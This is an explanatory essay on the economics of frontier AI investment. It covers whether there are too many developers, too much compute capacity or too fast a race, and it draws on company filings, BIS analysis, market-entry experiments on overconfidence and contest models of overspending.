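# Overconfident entry and overbuilding in frontier AI development and computing capacity

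## What would count as too many developers, too much compute or too fast a race

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train, or are trying to train, AI models at or near the best capability available. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to train models and run them for users. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run very large data centers and use or rent out the capacity. The five largest hyperscalers are on course to put more than a trillion dollars into AI-related capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) over 2025 and 2026, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks.

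Overconfidence is one explanation for the scale of spending on frontier AI. If each developer believes it will probably win, more companies enter the market than can profit from it, they order more computing capacity than they will need, and they rush development. This explanation draws on psychology and the economics of market entry. Other explanations are that firms know their odds and spend heavily anyway, or that they misjudge the whole market rather than their own place in it. Choosing between these explanations first requires defining "too many", "too much" and "too fast".

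### Where the money goes

Before a model earns anything, its developer pays for training runs, which are long computing jobs that fit the model to enormous amounts of data, and for the experiments that lead up to them. Once the model is finished, every user request costs money to run, so that expense grows with sales. The developer also has to reserve computing capacity for models and customers it does not have yet.

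The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, gives an unusually detailed view of all three. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, and the compute and infrastructure bill for research and future models at $9.7 billion. The trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, cites $8.9 billion from the same filing for all compute and infrastructure, so the two sets of figures must cover different costs. On either one, serving customers accounts for little more than a quarter of the bill at most, and most of the money is a bet on later models. OpenAI is in a similar position. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue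 of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

Orders for future capacity are larger still. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, leases chips for five years and has signed some power and facility contracts lasting 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub. It commits to the building before the chips. Its signed leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $321.4 billion six months later. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending whether or not anyone uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

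Some compute deals can end long before the buyer has paid the headline total. Anthropic agreed to pay the rocket company SpaceX, which also trains the Grok models, $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to an extract from SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) posted. Spending plans can also change within months. Stan (2026) found that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation.

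Very little of this counts as the developer's own capital spending. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Landlords, cloud providers and chip lessors pay for the rest, and they can borrow to do it because a developer has promised to pay rent. Suppliers sometimes back that promise. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or its data center partner Fluidstack stops paying, which makes the debt cheaper without Google or Broadcom lending the money.

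The same companies also deal with each other in several roles. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Circular financing is when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. A data center therefore rarely reflects one firm's judgment. A developer forecasts its needs, a hyperscaler or landlord decides whether to believe the forecast, and a lender decides whether to believe either of them. An error by any of them can lead to a building that nobody needs.

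### Entrants, capacity and speed

"Is there too much AI investment?" combines three questions that may have different answers, each judged against a stated standard. Excess entry means that more firms enter a market than the standard allows. Overbuilding means that firms build more capacity than the standard allows, given what they could have known at the time. A race is too fast if developers train and release stronger models sooner than the standard allows.

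The number of developers is only loosely connected to the amount of computing capacity. Two firms can overbuild without there being too many developers, and many small developers can share a modest stock of chips. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows that a company that turns out to be one developer too many can still rent its data centers to a rival that is short of them. The speed of the race depends partly on compute, but also on choices that don't require more chips, such as how long to test a model before release. A shortage of power might slow the race while firms keep signing contracts for more capacity than they will use.

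### Three standards that can conflict

Each definition above refers to "a stated standard", which could be any of three. The *expected-loss standard* counts an investment as excessive if the firm should have expected to lose money, given what it could know when it decided. The *social standard* counts it as excessive if society would have been better off with less of it. The *hindsight standard* counts it as excessive if the people who paid for it came to regret it.

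A firm can pass the expected-loss standard and fail the social one without making any mistake. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) explain why in *Free entry and social inefficiency*. In their basic model, identical firms sell the same product, each pays a fixed set-up cost to enter, and prices stay above the cost of making one more unit. A newcomer takes some of its sales from firms already in the market, which economists call business stealing. The newcomer counts those sales as a gain, but for society they are mostly a transfer between firms that took another set-up cost to bring about.

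Far more firms can enter a market than would be best for society. When demand is linear and each firm chooses its output given what the others produce, the number of firms that enter, E, and the number best for society, S, satisfy (E + 1)² = (S + 1)³. If three firms would be best, seven enter. Suppose that the price exceeds the running cost per unit by 8 minus total output, and that each firm pays 1 to enter. Seven firms each sell one unit at a margin of 1, which exactly covers the entry cost, so buyers gain 24.5 and the firms gain nothing. Three firms would each sell two units at a margin of 2 and earn 3 after the entry cost, so buyers would gain 18 and the firms 9, a total of 27. The total gain is therefore 2.5 lower with seven firms, even though none of them is overconfident or loses money.

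The result assumes that the products are similar. When buyers value variety, a newcomer creates benefits that it cannot charge for, and Mankiw and Whinston show that too few firms can then enter for the good of society. An AI developer could in principle lose its investors' money and still leave the public better off. Whether there are too many developers therefore depends a good deal on how similar users find rival AI models. It also depends on costs that the economic model leaves out, such as harm from accidents with badly tested systems to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

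Judging an investment in hindsight is the easiest standard to apply, but the least informative about whether the decision was sound. A $10 billion data center with a 30% chance of bringing in $40 billion and a 70% chance of bringing in nothing has an expected return of $12 billion. Building it is reasonable for a company that can survive the loss, even though the company will probably regret it. If the chance of success is only 20%, the expected return falls to $8 billion, which is less than the data center's cost. Building it is then a bad bet, though it will look like a good decision in hindsight if it succeeds.

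A bust across the whole industry is weaker evidence of overbuilding than it seems. If ten developers fail together because demand for AI fell short, that is closer to one failed bet than to ten, since all of them relied on the same demand. In the BIS model of AI investment, for example, the same capex can leave the sector with a surplus if AI delivers the expected revenue, or with a loss if productivity comes in at half the expected level and some of the financing unwinds. The BIS also observes that the canal, railway, 1920s and dotcom booms each had a real technological breakthrough behind them and drew in more capital than commercial returns "could ultimately justify". It makes that judgment in hindsight, about booms that people remember largely because they ended badly.

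Showing that a decision was wrong when it was made requires evidence from that time, including the forecasts and warnings available and what the firm assumed about its rivals. Anthropic's position in late 2026 is a current example. Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to a reported $16.8 billion. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) argues that the company can easily pay for its compute if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand is close to saturation. In either case, Anthropic will have signed for that compute under the same uncertainty.

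### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for several things at once. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated them:

- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is. A developer expects its next model to complete week-long engineering jobs, and the model manages day-long ones.
- Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among rivals than one does. A developer believes that it has the best research team in the industry when it has the third best.
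- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. A developer is 90% certain that its compute needs for 2029 lie within a narrow range, when the evidence supports a range five times as wide.

These errors need not occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but rank themselves below others. Suppose students expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very difficult and everyone scores 2. One student senses that she did badly and guesses that she scored 3. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her guess for them, 4, stays closer to her original expectation. She has overestimated her score but ranked herself below her classmates. Moore and Healy show that this pattern follows from ordinary Bayesian updating, the rational revision of beliefs on imperfect information, without any vanity. They cite an experiment in which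 the average participant estimated only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

Building a frontier model is extremely hard, so developers do not necessarily overplace themselves, though those who chose to enter may differ from those who stayed out. The evidence for overprecision is stronger. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) cites a study in which finance chiefs at large US companies gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the coming year's stock market return. The return fell within those ranges 33% of the time. A developer that signs a 20-year power contract is exposed to this kind of error even if it judges its own rank accurately.

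### Adding up the beliefs

Adding up firms' claimed chances of winning is a simple test for collective overconfidence. If only one firm can win, their true chances cannot total more than 100%. If five firms each claim a 40% chance, their claims total 200%, but their true chances average at most 20%. At most two of the five claims can be right, and the test does not show which ones are, or whether any are.

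The argument is much weaker if its assumptions are relaxed. If two firms can win, the firms' chances of winning can add up to 200%, and the same five claims no longer conflict. The firms may also mean different things by winning. One may mean being first to build a system that outperforms people at most work, while another may mean running a profitable business selling to banks. Both can succeed, so their chances shouldn't be added together.

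Public statements are poor evidence of belief. A chief executive who admitted to a one-in-ten chance of success would have trouble raising money or hiring researchers, and Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa list the strategic benefits of appearing confident among the standard explanations for overconfidence. Economists often infer beliefs from choices instead, such as executives' decisions to keep too much of their own wealth in their company's stock options.

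The total can also exceed 100% by luck, if each firm has good news about its own research and does not know that its rivals have some too. If firms reason well, the total will still average no more than 100% over many races, but there is only one race in frontier AI to observe.

Even if firms' sincere estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 200%, that would not show that any of them had spent too much. If the prize is worth $1 trillion and a firm that believes it has a 40% chance really has 20%, its chance is still worth $200 billion. Spending $50 billion to get that chance would be a good investment despite the firm's overconfidence.

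### Four explanations for the same spending

Heavy spending by many firms is what overconfidence would produce, and at least three other causes would produce it as well.

Competition can drive up investment even when no developer has misjudged its chances. In a contest, everyone spends but only one or a few win the prize, and each competitor may have good reason to spend more when the others do. The BIS suggests that the AI investment race "may be partly driven" by a perception that a few players with superior technology will end up dominating. If this kind of competition is the main cause of the race, correcting developers' views of their own abilities would change little.

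From outside, misjudging total demand looks much like overconfidence. Overconfident firms expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Firms that have misjudged demand may expect shares that add up correctly, but in a market that turns out to be half the size they forecast. Firms can also err in the other direction, and Anthropic told investors that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past. Internal forecasts of market share would distinguish the two explanations better than any public statement, but companies seldom publish them.

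A company that thinks it has a small chance of winning may still build if outside money is cheap and lenders, shareholders or suppliers will carry most of the loss. Spending should then follow the price and availability of credit more closely than news about the technology. The BIS found easy financial conditions throughout 2025, with narrow credit spreads (the extra interest that companies pay over safe borrowers) and record debt issuance by AI-related firms. But it attributes much of that ease to an appetite for risk that optimism about AI had itself increased. Cheap money and overconfidence are therefore hard to distinguish as causes, because investors may themselves be overconfident.

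## Market-entry experiments: when people enter too often and when too rarely

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to know why a firm entered a crowded market. It may have overestimated its own ability, misjudged how many rivals it would face, or known the odds and liked the risk. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo designed an experiment to separate these explanations in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), and later researchers have repeated, extended and disputed it.

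### Betting on one's own rank

In each round, 12 to 16 players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market. The experimenters announced beforehand the market's capacity, which was two, four, six or eight. Players who stayed out kept a $10 stake. Entrants ranked within the capacity shared $50, with higher ranks getting more, and the other entrants lost the $10. With a capacity of four, the successful entrants gained $20, $15, $10 and $5.

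If nine players enter a market with a capacity of four, four of them gain a total of $50 and the other five lose a total of $50, so the group breaks even. With a tenth entrant, the group loses $10. At any capacity, entrants lose money as a group when their number exceeds capacity by more than five, so their total profit measures how crowded the market was.

A random draw set the players' ranks in 12 of the rounds. In another 12, the same players' ranks depended on skill, measured by brain-teasers in two of the eight sessions and by a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. The random rounds show how much each player likes to gamble, because skill doesn't affect rank in them. The players did not learn their ranks until they had made all their entry decisions, so in the skill rounds they were betting on how good they thought they were.

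Across all eight sessions, entrants' total profit averaged $16.87 a round under random ranking and −$1.56 under skill ranking, according to the summary in Danková and Servátka's *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019). The difference amounts to nearly two extra entrants per round under skill ranking. They pushed total profit only slightly below zero because entry under random ranking was well short of the break-even point.

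The way volunteers were recruited made a large difference to profit. For four of the sessions, the invitation explained that performance on sports and current-events trivia would determine the payoff, and that very good players might earn a considerable sum. Among these volunteers, profit fell from $13.96 under random ranking to −$13.13 under skill ranking. In the four sessions with an ordinary invitation, it fell only from $19.79 to $10.83. (The two skill-ranking figures average −$1.15 rather than −$1.56, a difference too small to matter here.) Camerer and Lovallo called the cause *reference-group neglect*, meaning that the volunteers knew they were good at trivia but did not allow for everyone else having answered the same invitation.

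Players might also have crowded into the skill rounds because they expected few others to enter. To check, Camerer and Lovallo had everyone forecast the number of entrants in each round. A player who forecasts F entrants in a market with capacity c must expect the average entrant to earn (50 − 10(F − c))/F dollars. With a capacity of four, a player who forecasts seven entrants expects an average profit of about $2.86, so she may enter even if she thinks she is only average. If she forecasts ten, she expects an average loss of $1, so entering makes sense only if she thinks she will beat the average.

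If players had underestimated how many rivals would enter, they would have expected higher average profits in the skill rounds than in the random ones. Camerer and Lovallo found the opposite in the six quiz sessions, and most players' forecasts were unbiased, as Hogarth and Karelaia note in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, which points to overplacement. Another possible explanation is that players enjoyed being tested on a favorite subject. People who volunteer for a sports quiz may accept slightly lower earnings to take part, and the random rounds control for a taste for gambling but not for this enjoyment.

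### Two attempts to repeat the result

All the players in the six quiz sessions were men. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women, first with 118 students in New Zealand and then with 112 in Brno, Czech Republic. The New Zealand version followed the original closely but used mazes instead of brain-teasers. In Brno the players added up numbers, a task on which earlier research had found no difference between men and women.

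| Average total profit per round | Random ranking | Skill ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentioning skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| New Zealand, ordinary invitation | NZ$25.21 | NZ$23.75 |
| New Zealand, invitation mentioning skill | NZ$33.33 | NZ$28.54 |
| Brno, ordinary invitation | 260 koruna | 210 koruna |
| Brno, invitation mentioning skill | 210 koruna | 204 koruna |

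*Stakes and prizes in Brno were ten times as large in number, so 100 koruna there corresponds to $10 in the original.*

Neither of the main findings held up. Skill ranking added about half an entrant per round in New Zealand and a third of one in Brno. In each experiment, a profit difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in five. The New Zealand quiz sessions alone gave a somewhat stronger hint of the original effect. Mentioning skill in the invitation did not reliably widen the gap in either country. Entrants as a group made money in most skill-ranked rounds (76 of 96 in New Zealand and 69 of 96 in Brno), so by the expected-loss standard these markets were seldom overcrowded.

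Women in New Zealand who had volunteered for a test of skill entered 27% of the time, compared with 43% for women who had received the ordinary invitation. They also did worse on the quiz than the men who had volunteered with them, so their caution was justified. But the presence of women does not seem to explain why the original result disappeared, because men did not react more strongly to skill ranking than women in either experiment. Danková and Servátka list other possible explanations, including the country, the two decades between the studies, the MBA students in two of the original sessions and small differences in recruitment. Volunteers for the skill sessions did no better on the tests than anyone else, so the invitations may not have attracted people with unusual confidence in their abilities.

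Each of the three experiments had only eight groups of players. Reference-group neglect may well be real, but the evidence for it comes mainly from four sessions with American men in the 1990s.

### Easy contests fill up and hard ones do not

The perceived difficulty of a contest affects entry more reliably. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015), 160 people took two ten-question quizzes, one easy (average score 7.0) and one hard (average score 3.6). Each person then chose which quiz to compete on, against those in their group of 40 who had chosen the same one. One quiz carried a $90 prize and the other $45. A lottery picked the winner, with more tickets for people who ranked higher.

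Of the 160 participants, 107 chose the easy quiz. It attracted 70% of them when it carried the larger prize and still attracted 64% when it carried the smaller one. People who chose it could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have had better prospects if they had switched. Participants had expected the easy quiz to be more crowded, predicting on average that 59% of people would choose it.

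Moore and Healy described a tendency for people to rank themselves too low on hard tasks. In *Bayesian Overconfidence*, they explain that people rank themselves too high on easy tasks because they underestimate everyone else's scores even more than their own.

Suppose ten equally able people take a quiz, each expecting everyone to score 5 out of 10. The quiz is easy, and everyone scores 8. Each person then moves her estimate of her own score two-thirds of the way from 5 to 8, but her estimate of the others' scores only one-third of the way, so she puts herself at 7 and the others at 6. After a hard quiz, the same adjustment would lead her to rate herself below the others.

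These ten people can now each pay $10 to enter a contest for a single $60 prize, which all entrants are in fact equally likely to win. Six entrants would break even on average. After the easy quiz, all ten believe they are ahead, and if they all enter, they will pay $100 in total for a $60 prize. After the hard quiz, all ten believe they are behind. If only two enter, each pays $10 for an even chance at $60, and each of the other eight has passed up a good bet.

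Mistakes about rank would cancel out over many quizzes of varying difficulty, but in any one contest everybody errs in the same direction.

Cain and colleagues then repeated their experiment with another 160 people, who could enter either contest or decline both and take a 10% chance of $15. The easy quiz still drew 64%, while the hard quiz's share fell from 33% to 21%, and the remaining 15% stayed out. Half of the participants had to estimate everyone's scores and choices before choosing, but this made no difference, and 65% of them chose the easy quiz. Cain and colleagues conclude that the main problem is underestimating competitors rather than forgetting them, which differs from Camerer and Lovallo's explanation.

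Earlier studies had found the same reversal. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied company founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it, and players in an entry game. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and relatively little on the strength of the competition. In the game, too many people entered when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard (Collins, *Overconfidence*). In *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, Moore and Cain (2007) gave players full feedback over 12 rounds, but excess entry into the easy contests persisted.

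Evidence from real industries is weaker. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to succeed in various industries, and compared the answers with each industry's rate of new-firm entry. Entry rates were higher in industries that people thought they understood. Bars and restaurants gained 446 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, compared with 233 in fishing, hunting and trapping, although metal mining, which people rated as hard, gained 426. A high entry rate isn't necessarily excessive. People may also think an industry is easy because they see many firms starting up in it.

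### Disappointed entrants without average overconfidence

New firms can fail at a high rate even when their founders are unbiased. Hogarth and Karelaia show this with a model in which each potential founder has a true skill level and an impression of it. These impressions are correct on average but unreliable for any one person. People enter if they expect to at least break even after discounting their impression for its unreliability, and they succeed if their true skill is above a threshold.

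In one version, 31% of the population has enough skill to succeed, and the correlation between impression and skill is 0.5. About 11% of people enter, and 35% of those fail. Of the people who stay out, 26% would have succeeded, but nobody observes their missed opportunities. The failed entrants may regret entering, so their entry looks excessive by the hindsight standard, but it was a sound bet by the expected-loss standard.

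Bias affects how many people enter and what share of them fail, but entrants can fail without it. If everyone's impression is too high by 0.9 standard deviations, 38% of the population enters and half of the entrants fail. If everyone's impression is too low by the same amount, fewer than 2% enter, and a fifth of them still fail. A list of bankrupt AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that AI founders as a group had overrated themselves.

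Hogarth and Karelaia apply the same reasoning to Camerer and Lovallo. A player who follows sport has some information about her rank in a quiz round and none in a random round, so she may have a good reason to enter only when skill counts. This is a fair objection to treating the higher entry rate alone as evidence of overconfidence, but it does not explain why the volunteers lost $13.13 a round. Players who judge their chances correctly should not expect to lose money as a group, because each of them could have stayed out.

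The best-known survey of founders is open to a similar criticism. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg (1988) questioned 2,994 entrepreneurs, of whom 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or better and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39% put the chance that high for a business like theirs. Hogarth and Karelaia point out that the survey left out people who considered starting a business but decided against it. Those who go ahead will be more confident than those who don't, whether or not people in general are overconfident.

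It is also unclear whether 70% was too high, because that depends on whether a founder who sells the firm or leaves to do something else counts as having failed. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one estimate that implies about a third of new firms close unsuccessfully within four years, and another that three-quarters don't last beyond five.

Self-selection does not fully explain the founders' optimism, however. Those who claimed to be certain of success were wrong about the odds on any definition of success. In Hogarth and Karelaia's unbiased example, 83% of entrants overestimate their skill, but that figure uses their raw impressions. If founders discounted those impressions properly before stating their chances, their answers would be right on average, even among entrants. A founder who tells an interviewer her chances without discounting them is overconfident in what she states, even if her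 decision to enter was sensible.

### Shipowners who overlook other shipowners' orders

Firms can also overbuild without believing they are better than their rivals. *Competition neglect* means reacting to high demand without allowing for the capacity that rivals will add in response. Suppose a rise in trade creates work for 20 more ships, and ten owners each order four. Each owner may have forecast demand correctly and may consider itself average, but together they have ordered 40 ships, twice as many as needed.

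Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied investment in dry bulk shipping, the trade in cargoes such as coal and grain. When shipping earnings are high, owners pay high prices for used ships and order more new ones, but their later returns are low. In the paper's model, owners overestimate how long a surge in demand will last and only partly account for the ships their competitors will order. An earlier version (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) reports that both mistakes are needed to explain the data.

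Shipowners are professionals with a lot of money at risk, so this is stronger evidence about investment than any quiz. But Greenwood and Hanson inferred the owners' beliefs from prices, orders and returns, and low returns after a boom could also mean that investors accept lower returns when times are good. The pattern also may not hold across the whole shipping industry. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, found that investors in container ships also overestimated how long high earnings would last, but its test for competition neglect was not statistically significant.

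Data centers, like ships, take time to build and last for years, and customers can often use one company's capacity in place of another's. A hyperscaler could forecast the demand for AI correctly, believe that it was no better than its rivals, and still have empty buildings because four other companies had built for the same customers. Quiz experiments are a better guide to the number of frontier developers than to data center construction, because rank matters more among developers.

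### From quizzes to frontier models

Judging by the quiz evidence, the difficulty of training a frontier model should deter too many people. But the experts who do enter are self-selected, which has the opposite effect. Cain and colleagues observe that the two effects can offset each other, sometimes leaving entrants with an accurate idea of their rank.

The closest match in the experiments is the 21% who chose the hard quiz when they were free to decline both quizzes. On average they answered 2.3 questions correctly, against 1.9 for all participants. They guessed that they had scored 5.3 and that the others had averaged 5.1. Their guess for themselves was more than double their actual score, but they were right that they were ahead, and if anything they underestimated their lead. Similarly, a developer could promise far more than its next model will deliver and still judge its position relative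 to competitors realistically.

But that lead was relative to everyone who took the quiz, and those who entered the hard contest competed only with one another. Similarly, a research team may be far better than most machine learning groups and still be typical of those building frontier models. If it compares itself with the wider field, it will overrate its chances in the way Camerer and Lovallo described.

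It is also not obvious that frontier AI is a "hard" task in the relevant sense. In Moore and Healy's account, difficulty depends on how people perform compared with what they expected, however impressive the feat. A developer whose models keep exceeding its own forecasts is like a student who finds the quiz surprisingly easy. It sees its own progress in detail but almost none of its rivals' unreleased work, so it may conclude that it has pulled ahead when everyone has advanced just as far. This is an inference from the quiz results, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

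Unlike quiz players, developers can judge their rivals by trying out their released models. Cain and colleagues think that better information about competitors may be the most effective remedy for misjudging one's rank. But a later study, summarized by IESE Insight, traces overplacement mainly to people overestimating themselves. Knowing a rival's exact test scores won't help much if a developer is wrong about what its own next model can do.

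The experiments differ from the AI industry in several other ways. The players were mostly students, risking $10 that the experimenters had given them or competing for prizes of up to $90. People take more care when billions are at stake, but they also get fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Camerer and Lovallo's players knew how many of them could succeed, whereas AI developers have to guess how many of them the market will support.

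The quiz players also didn't have to persuade anyone else to pay their entry fee. Outside investors might screen out overconfident founders, since they hear many pitches and can notice when the claims conflict. They might also make the problem worse by backing the founders who sound most certain. Hogarth and Karelaia cite research in which venture capitalists counted self-confidence in a founder's favor. They also cite a study of 51 venture capitalists in Silicon Valley, 96% of whom overestimated their own ability to predict which ventures would succeed.

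In all of these experiments, a player's rank depended on a test score or a random draw. Players could not spend money to improve their rank, whereas AI developers spend most of their money trying to improve theirs.

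## Why well-informed competitors can also overspend

When firms can spend money to improve their chances of winning, a whole industry can overspend even if every firm judges its own ability, its rivals and the market correctly. Two attempts to measure this for AI reach opposite conclusions. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, while *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) concludes that developers invest too little in improving their models. Neither result depends on overconfidence. The papers disagree about how far a firm's profit differs from what its investment adds for everyone.

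### What a new developer takes and what it gives away

Suppose a new developer expects to earn $10 billion from a model that costs $8 billion to develop, and that $7 billion of those earnings is profit its rivals would otherwise have made. Entering makes sense for the developer because it would make a $2 billion profit. But the $7 billion is the kind of business stealing that Mankiw and Whinston described. The industry as a whole would earn only $3 billion more while spending $8 billion more, so if only profits counted, the developer's entry would waste $5 billion.

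Users also gain when a model is worth more to them than they pay for it. If the newcomer leaves users more than $5 billion better off, society gains from the extra developer. But a developer that expects to earn only $6 billion from a model that costs $8 billion won't enter the market, even if it would take just $1 billion from rivals and give users $20 billion in benefits.

Innovators usually capture only a small share of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that they captured about 2.2% of the value of technological advances in US business between 1948 and 2001. They kept around 7% at first, but those profits then eroded at about 20% a year. If AI is at all similar, users will receive nearly all of the benefit, which seems to be a strong argument that developers invest too little.

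But Nordhaus's figure is an average over everything that innovation contributed. The benefit of adding a tenth developer is how much better off users are than they would have been with the other nine. If a rival would have released an equally good model three months later, the newcomer has only given users that model three months sooner. The estimate is a good reason to expect large benefits from AI as a whole, but a weak argument for adding one more developer.

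### A contest in which everyone knows the odds

Business stealing becomes more severe when firms compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Economists often use Gordon Tullock's model, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x, its rivals together spend Y and the prize is worth V, the firm's expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)², so it should keep spending until that amount falls to one dollar. With n equal firms, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and their total is V(n − 1)/n.

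With a $1 trillion prize and five firms, each firm would spend $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each has a 20% chance of winning, worth $200 billion, so its expected profit is $40 billion. All five investments are sound by the expected-loss standard, though four of the firms will lose everything they spent.

No firm can do better by holding back alone. If one firm halves its spending to $80 billion, its chance of winning falls to about 11% and its expected profit to $31 billion. If all five halved their spending, each would still have a 20% chance of winning and an expected profit of $120 billion, but each would then be tempted to spend more than agreed.

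Additional competitors raise total spending and leave less profit for each firm. Two firms would spend half of the prize and expect $250 billion each, while ten would spend 90% of it and expect $10 billion each. If entering also costs $10 billion, firms will keep joining until there are ten. They then spend $900 billion on competing and $100 billion on entering, which together equal the whole prize. Economists call this full rent dissipation, and it happens here even though no firm expects a loss.

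These totals depend heavily on how the contest works. If luck or talent matters more, so that a firm's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending, the five firms spend $400 billion instead of $800 billion. Total spending also falls, to $675 billion, if there are two prizes of $500 billion and the second winner is drawn in the same way from the four remaining firms.

How much of the spending is wasted depends on what it buys. If the prize would exist anyway and the contest only decides who gets it, society could have had the same benefit for almost nothing. But some of the spending is worthwhile if it makes AI better or brings it sooner, and Tullock's formula does not measure how much. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri also treat the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as an innovation contest driven by winner-takes-all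 effects. Tullock's basic version also assumes that firms know their odds exactly, which developers who overestimate their chances would not.

### Building for more customers than usually come

A firm can also end up with idle data centers for a reason unrelated to its rivals. Suppose a company must decide now how much computing capacity to have in three years, and that it will need between 5 and 15 gigawatts, with every amount in that range equally likely. (The industry measures data centers by the power they draw.) Each unneeded gigawatt costs the company $1 billion, and each gigawatt it lacks costs $4 billion, because it has to turn away customers and some of them never return.

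Adding capacity is worthwhile as long as four times the chance of needing it exceeds the chance of leaving it idle. The two are equal when the chance of needing it is 20%, so the company should build enough to meet the 80th percentile of demand, which is 13 gigawatts. More generally, the right percentile is the cost of a missing unit divided by the combined cost of a missing unit and an idle one, which here is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

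A company that follows this rule will have idle capacity four times out of five, and on average about a quarter of what it built will be unused. Even so, shortages and idle capacity together cost it an average of $4 billion if it builds 13 gigawatts, compared with $6.25 billion if it builds only the 10 gigawatts it expects to need. If many companies face the same uncertain demand and make the same calculation, they will usually all have too much capacity at the same time. The industry would then look irrational, even though each company had made a sensible decision to guard against shortages.

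Overprecision makes this kind of overbuilding less likely. When shortages cost more than surpluses, a firm that is too sure of its forecast sees less reason to keep spare capacity. If the company wrongly believed its needs would lie between 9 and 11 gigawatts, it would build only 10.6.

The insurance may be sensible for the company but not for society. If a rival has room for the customers that the company turns away, much of the company's $4 billion loss is the rival's gain. If the rival gains $3 billion, a missing gigawatt costs society $1 billion, the same as an idle one. The best amount to build for society is then 10 gigawatts, so the other three are excessive even though they meet the expected-loss standard.

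### An estimate of overinvestment in AI

Rungcharoenkitkul combines several of these forces in a model of AI investment that the BIS published as a working paper in July 2026. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue, and they choose both how much money to commit and when. Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals to get realistic magnitudes.

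*The AI investment race* estimates in its main result that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, under assumptions it describes as conservative. The ratio rises to about three where demand for AI is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract little extra use. Even the higher ratio implies that about a third of the investment would be worth making. Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate therefore treats much AI spending as productive, whereas almost none would be in a pure Tullock contest over a prize that already exists.

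Competition for a dominant position can lead even well-informed firms to overspend, because each firm counts the increase in its own chance of winning but not the equal reduction in its rivals' chances.

Inelastic demand probably makes overspending worse because extra capacity then creates little extra value. Suppose the industry doubles its capacity. Total revenue rises by 40% if a 30% price cut is enough to fill that capacity, but falls by 20% if it takes a 60% cut. A firm might still want to build in the second case because the new capacity could win customers from its rivals, even though the industry as a whole would be spending money to expand while its revenue fell.

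Firms can also gain a head start by committing money before they know how productive AI will be. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush to commit makes a bust more likely, and that larger booms end in deeper busts. Shortages may add to the rush. The BIS warns that firms facing bottlenecks in electricity, chips and grid equipment may try to lock in capacity through long contracts, which leave them more exposed if demand falls short of expectations.

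Debt makes losses larger when an investment disappoints. A firm that cannot repay its lenders may have to sell its equipment quickly, and AI hardware is too specialized to be much use outside the industry. The most likely buyers are other AI firms, which may be short of money for the same reason, so prices fall and everyone's equipment loses value as collateral. *The AI investment race* reports that losses from these fire sales grow with the amount of debt.

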